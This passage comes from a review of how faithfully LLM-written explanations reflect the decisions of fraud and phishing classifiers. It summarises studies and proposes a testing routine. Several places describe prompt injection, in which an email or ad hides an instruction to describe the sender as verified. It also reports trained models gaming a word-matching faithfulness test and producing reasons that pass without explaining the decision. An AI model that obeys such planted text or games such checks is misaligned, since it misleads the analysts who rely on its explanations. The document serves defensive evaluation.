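where p is 0 if the fixed rules consider the email harmless, 0.6 if they call for a review and 1 if they indicate phishing. The email counts as phishing if r is above a set threshold. A phishing verdict from the fixed rules also stands by itself.

Suppose the three similarities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the fixed rules call for a review because of problems with the sender's records. Then n is 0.865 and 0.7n + 0.3p is about 0.79, so r remains 0.865 and the sender's records have no effect on the score. If the language model cites those records as a warning sign, the checker will still accept the claim, because the problems are real. The explanation would be grounded but cite a cue that didn't affect the verdict, much like the sentence about cash in the cleaner ad.

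The attack types that CyberCane names never affect its verdict, although the language model receives them as evidence. A developer could fix this by giving the language model only the evidence that changed the score. Errors of interpretation, which were common in Hakim and colleagues' audit, would remain.

*EXPLICATE* (2025) describes a phishing detector in which a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, makes the decision. It adds up weighted features:

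log-odds of phishing = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a feature of the email, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Since each feature contributes exactly its weight times its value, a developer can know what moved the score. The system also runs two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, and gives the results to DeepSeek v3, which writes the explanation.

DeepSeek also receives the original email, so its explanation can cite reasons the regression didn't use. If the regression's prediction depended on the word "account" and DeepSeek cited a suspicious link, the explanation could be true and useful but have nothing to do with the verdict. The reported consistency between DeepSeek's output and the regression's prediction is 96.8%, which suggests that the two usually agree on the email, but they could agree for different reasons.

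Showing the email to the language model also lets the attacker influence the explanation, for example by hiding an instruction in the text to describe the sender as verified. The instruction would not change the verdict, but the explanation might lead an analyst to overrule it.

Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, give the language model Mistral 7B only the names of the features and their SHAP values. The model can still add material of its own. Their example explanation, for a passenger on the Titanic, includes the claim that first-class travel "historically had a higher survival rate", which is true but comes from general knowledge and not from the SHAP values. In fraud detection, a language model might similarly turn a small SHAP value for cash payment into a sentence about tax evasion.

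Zeng and Zhu conclude from examples that the text keeps the accuracy of the SHAP values, and they propose a user study as a next step. But in the money mule reports at OCBC, a model with the same kind of input sometimes exaggerated a feature's importance tenfold. When the evidence is a short list of numbers, a fixed template may be the better choice because it can't exaggerate, although it reads less smoothly.

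### Asking the model to revise its reason

These designs require rebuilding the classifier. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, instead tried to improve the reason after the model had given its answer. The model first writes a reason as usual. It then receives feedback, rewrites the reason, and repeats this for up to three rounds. The researchers compared two kinds of feedback:

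- The model criticizes its own reason in ordinary prose.
- The model receives a list of the five words in the record that mattered most to its answer.

The word list came either from the model itself, which scored each word when asked, or from attribution methods that use its internal computations. Wang and Atanasova tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks. They measured faithfulness with the insertion test, in which a reason fails if it doesn't mention an added word that changed the answer. These are the failure rates after three rounds, averaged over the four models:

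| Task | First reason | Self-criticism in prose | Word list from the model | Word list from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the nonsensical sentence | 71% | 62% | 51% | 50% |
| Common-sense questions | 48% | 43% | 30% | 30% |
| Sentence logic | 46% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Average | 55% | 48% | 37% | 36% |

"Attention" here means the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. The model's own list worked almost as well, which is useful for fraud teams that use commercial models and can't see their internal computations. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

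However, the insertion test was the only test of faithfulness, and a word list can improve the result even if its words are chosen at random. The cleaner ad has eleven words after an insertion, so a list of five random words would include the inserted one 45% of the time. If the model worked every listed word into its reason, a random list could cut a failure rate of 55% to about 30%. The reduction would be smaller for longer records. A team that tries the method should therefore compare it with random lists and check how often the reasons mention words that had no effect.

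The reasons also grew longer with each round, which gave them more chances to include the inserted word. Length can't fully explain the improvement, though, because the criticism in prose produced the longest reasons and the smallest gain.

### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues went further and trained models to be faithful. They used two kinds of edit. One added a random word to the record, and the other added someone's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that a certain wrong answer is correct. The training works as follows:

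1. The model answers the original and the edited question, which shows whether the edit changed its answer.
2. The model writes 16 reasons for its answer to the edited question.
3. A reason earns 1 point if it mentions an edit that changed the answer, or leaves out an edit that didn't. Otherwise it earns nothing.
4. The training makes reasons that earned points more likely in future.

Half of the training examples contained an edit that changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the edit would earn only half the points. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on sentence logic and questions about social situations, then tested both models on new examples of those tasks. They also tested them on picking the nonsensical sentence and answering questions that need several steps, two tasks left out of the training.

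The table gives the correlation between whether an edit changed the answer and whether the reason mentioned it, before and after training.

| Model and training edits | Same edits, same tasks | Same edits, new tasks | Other kind of edit, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.18 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
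| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 | 0.21 → 0.21 |

The models learned what the researchers trained them to do. Training on opinions carried over well to new tasks for Qwen and partly for Llama. After training on random words, both models still scored close to zero on new tasks. Training on one kind of edit barely helped with the other.

The one exception is Llama's rise from 0.05 to 0.18. Cheah and colleagues write that the 0.18 came from training on random words and testing on opinions, and they take it as a hint that Llama had learned a general rule about disclosure. But their results table lists the 0.18 under training on opinions and testing on random words. The score barely changed when Llama was trained on random words and tested on opinions, which is the result their argument depends on.

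Opinions may carry over to new tasks because they are easier to handle. An opinion that changes the model's answer usually changes it to the suggested one, so a model could do well by mentioning the teacher whenever their answers match, even with no other information about its decision. This would still be useful in fraud detection, where a record may contain a colleague's note or an old risk score, but it wouldn't help with the name Marta, which doesn't suggest a label in words.

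The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit had changed their answer. These models became better at detecting influential edits but still failed to mention them in their reasons.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which edits changed the model's answers, but they didn't update those records as the model changed, so there is some doubt about what the scores measure. They also didn't measure whether training made the answers less accurate, which would be the first thing for a bank or police unit to check.

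For some cues, such as the contact's name, removing the influence is better than disclosing it. Chua and colleagues, cited by Cheah and colleagues, trained models to resist irrelevant hints, which leaves the models with fewer hidden influences to disclose.

### Learning the test

Any method that rewards a model for passing a test may teach it to pass without making its reasons more faithful. Cheah and colleagues checked for two such shortcuts, copying from the question and writing shorter reasons. They found no significant increase in copying. The reasons did become shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. Shorter reasons are less likely to mention a harmless word by accident, but they give reviewers less context.

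Two of the published examples show subtler problems. In one, Llama has to choose what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Adding the odd word "tutorially" to one option led Llama to choose a different one, about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, Llama's reason earned the point because it contained "tutorially". But Llama wrote that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", which contradicts the chosen answer, and didn't mention that the odd word had changed anything.

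In the other example, the added word was "smilingly". Before training, Qwen explained that the text didn't confirm "the idea of smiling", which is a fair account of what had changed. This explanation scored nothing because the program didn't count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". A trained version gave the same reason using the exact adverb and scored a point, although its explanation was hardly more informative.

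A program that searches a reason for a word can't tell whether the reason describes that word's role correctly. A fraud team that trains on such a test should have people read some of the reasons that pass, and should keep at least one kind of edit out of training. If training uses added words, for example, the final test could delete whole lines or swap names. By that standard, Cheah and colleagues' method works for the kinds of edits used in training but can't yet be relied on for others.

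### How little is known about real use

Keyur Gabani's *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* reviews 49 sources up to May 2026, 18 of them on fraud and investigation. The 49 sources include benchmarks and surveys as well as working systems.

None of the 18 fraud sources clearly reported how long each decision took or what it cost in dollars. None tested calibration, meaning whether about 80% of the cases rated 80% likely to be fraud turn out to be fraud. Only three included evidence from people or users. Gabani lists the integrity of explanations among the areas with the weakest evidence. Integrity here means whether evidence supports the explanations and whether tests can catch invented or unfaithful ones.

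Gabani coded the sources alone, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. Companies also have good reason not to publish details that could help criminals, and some may have tested their systems more thoroughly than the public record suggests. But an agency buying such a system can't assume its vendor has done so, and should ask for the test results.

### When a warning is wrong but convincing

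People often like LLM-written explanations. In *APOLLO*, Desolda (2024) asked 20 people to compare GPT-written phishing warnings with a manually written one and those in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The participants' ratings, which measure plausibility, suggested that the GPT warnings can be easier to understand, more interesting and more trustworthy.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) analysed the behaviour of 750 people who believed they were trying out a new email program. The inbox held 14 emails, two of which were phishing. Clicking a phishing link brought up a warning with an explanation written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B or human experts. One genuine email also triggered a warning, to simulate a false alarm.

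Some explanations described a suspicious feature of the email, and others described what would have made it safe. Among people shown the first kind, those given Claude's explanations ignored 7% to 9% of the warnings about real phishing, and those given Llama's ignored about 14% to 15%. Cau and colleagues found no significant difference between Claude and the experts, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, so their conclusion that an LLM can replace the experts without weakening protection goes too far.

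The false warnings are more relevant to unfaithful reasons. People given Llama's explanations ignored 14.6% of the true warnings and 14.4% of the false ones, so the explanations don't appear to have helped them tell the two apart. People given the experts' explanations ignored fewer than 10% of the false warnings, so these were at least as hard to dismiss as false warnings with Llama's explanations.

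Participants lost nothing by obeying a false warning, since the inbox belonged to a fictional employee, and every group saw some explanation. The warning itself may have mattered more than its wording. *Enhancing Phishing Defenses* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment with 900 people, also varied whether warnings had explanations. According to Cau and colleagues, people ignored 20.8% of generic phishing warnings but only 11.8% of those with an explanation. Greco and colleagues suggest that false alarms may call for simpler warnings or no explanation, but this is hard to apply because a system that could identify its false alarms wouldn't raise them.

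Cau and colleagues did not use a classifier to choose the genuine email in their experiment. They forced the warning to appear and told each LLM which feature to explain, so the explanation couldn't have been faithful to any classifier's decision. They also removed invented details by hand, so explanations may be worse in real use.

The researchers excluded two models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because both refused to produce an explanation for the genuine email. In a real system, such a refusal could be valuable. If another program sets the verdict and the language model can't find anything to support it, a person should probably look at the case again.

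Fraud analysts have more training than email users and usually more time, so they may be harder to mislead. But Palod and colleagues' participants also accepted more wrong answers when they saw an argument for those answers. Gabani's list of future studies includes a controlled test of whether LLM case summaries make reviewers more accurate or just more reliant on the model.

### A test routine, cheapest steps first

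An agency could start with a sample of 200 ads that includes both labels, borderline cases and known errors. It should save the exact input, full prompt and raw reply for each ad. The costs below are rough estimates for a classifier that cites about three details per reason.

| Step | What the agency does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Look up details | Search each input for the quotations, names and numbers in the reason | No model calls |
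| Predict labels | Have another model guess the label of a similar ad, with and without the reason | 400 calls |
| Plant an instruction | Add a sentence that tells the model to describe the advertiser as verified, and run each ad five times | 1,000 calls |
| Measure instability | Run each ad five times as written and five times with harmless rewording | 2,000 calls |
| Delete cited details | Remove one cited detail at a time and run each version five times | 3,000 calls |
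| Change uncited details | Change the contact's name, gender and nationality, with five runs each | 3,000 calls |
| Grade the claims | Have two people check every reason for overreach, at three minutes each | 20 hours |
| Teach a copy a known rule | Train a copy of the classifier on an invented rule and see whether its reasons state the rule | A training run |
| Test the reviewers | Give analysts right and wrong labels, with and without reasons | 800 decisions |

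The planted instruction belongs near the top because criminals write many of the records. Gabani cites a public competition in which such attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. At the lowest rate, someone making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

An agency can stop testing as soon as it finds a serious failure. If the reasons often cite details that aren't in the ads, there is little point in paying for 3,000 calls to find out whether those details affected the decisions. The results of deleting or changing details can be interpreted only by comparing them with the results of harmless rewording. With 200 ads, an agency can detect only fairly large effects, so detecting smaller ones requires samples closer in size to those Arcuschin and colleagues used.

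How to test the written reasons depends on the classifier's design. If the classifier fills in a checklist, the tester should record how each edit changes the individual answers as well as the label. If a selector chooses the passages, the tester should first check whether the edit changes the selection. If another system sets the verdict from a known formula, code can compare the explanation with each feature's contribution, which makes most of the model calls unnecessary.

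The computing time needed to train a copy is harder to estimate. Cheah and colleagues needed about 60 hours per model on a single graphics card, but their models had 8 billion parameters and they used a more demanding kind of training.

The test of reviewers comes last because analysts' time is expensive. Half of the 800 decisions would include the model's reason and half only its label. If analysts accept 50% of wrong labels without a reason, reliably detecting a rise to 60% takes roughly 400 decisions about wrong labels in each group. Adding an equal number of correct labels would bring the total to 1,600, and the agency would need still more if each analyst judged many cases. With only 800 decisions, half of them about correct labels, the test could detect a rise of about 14 percentage points.
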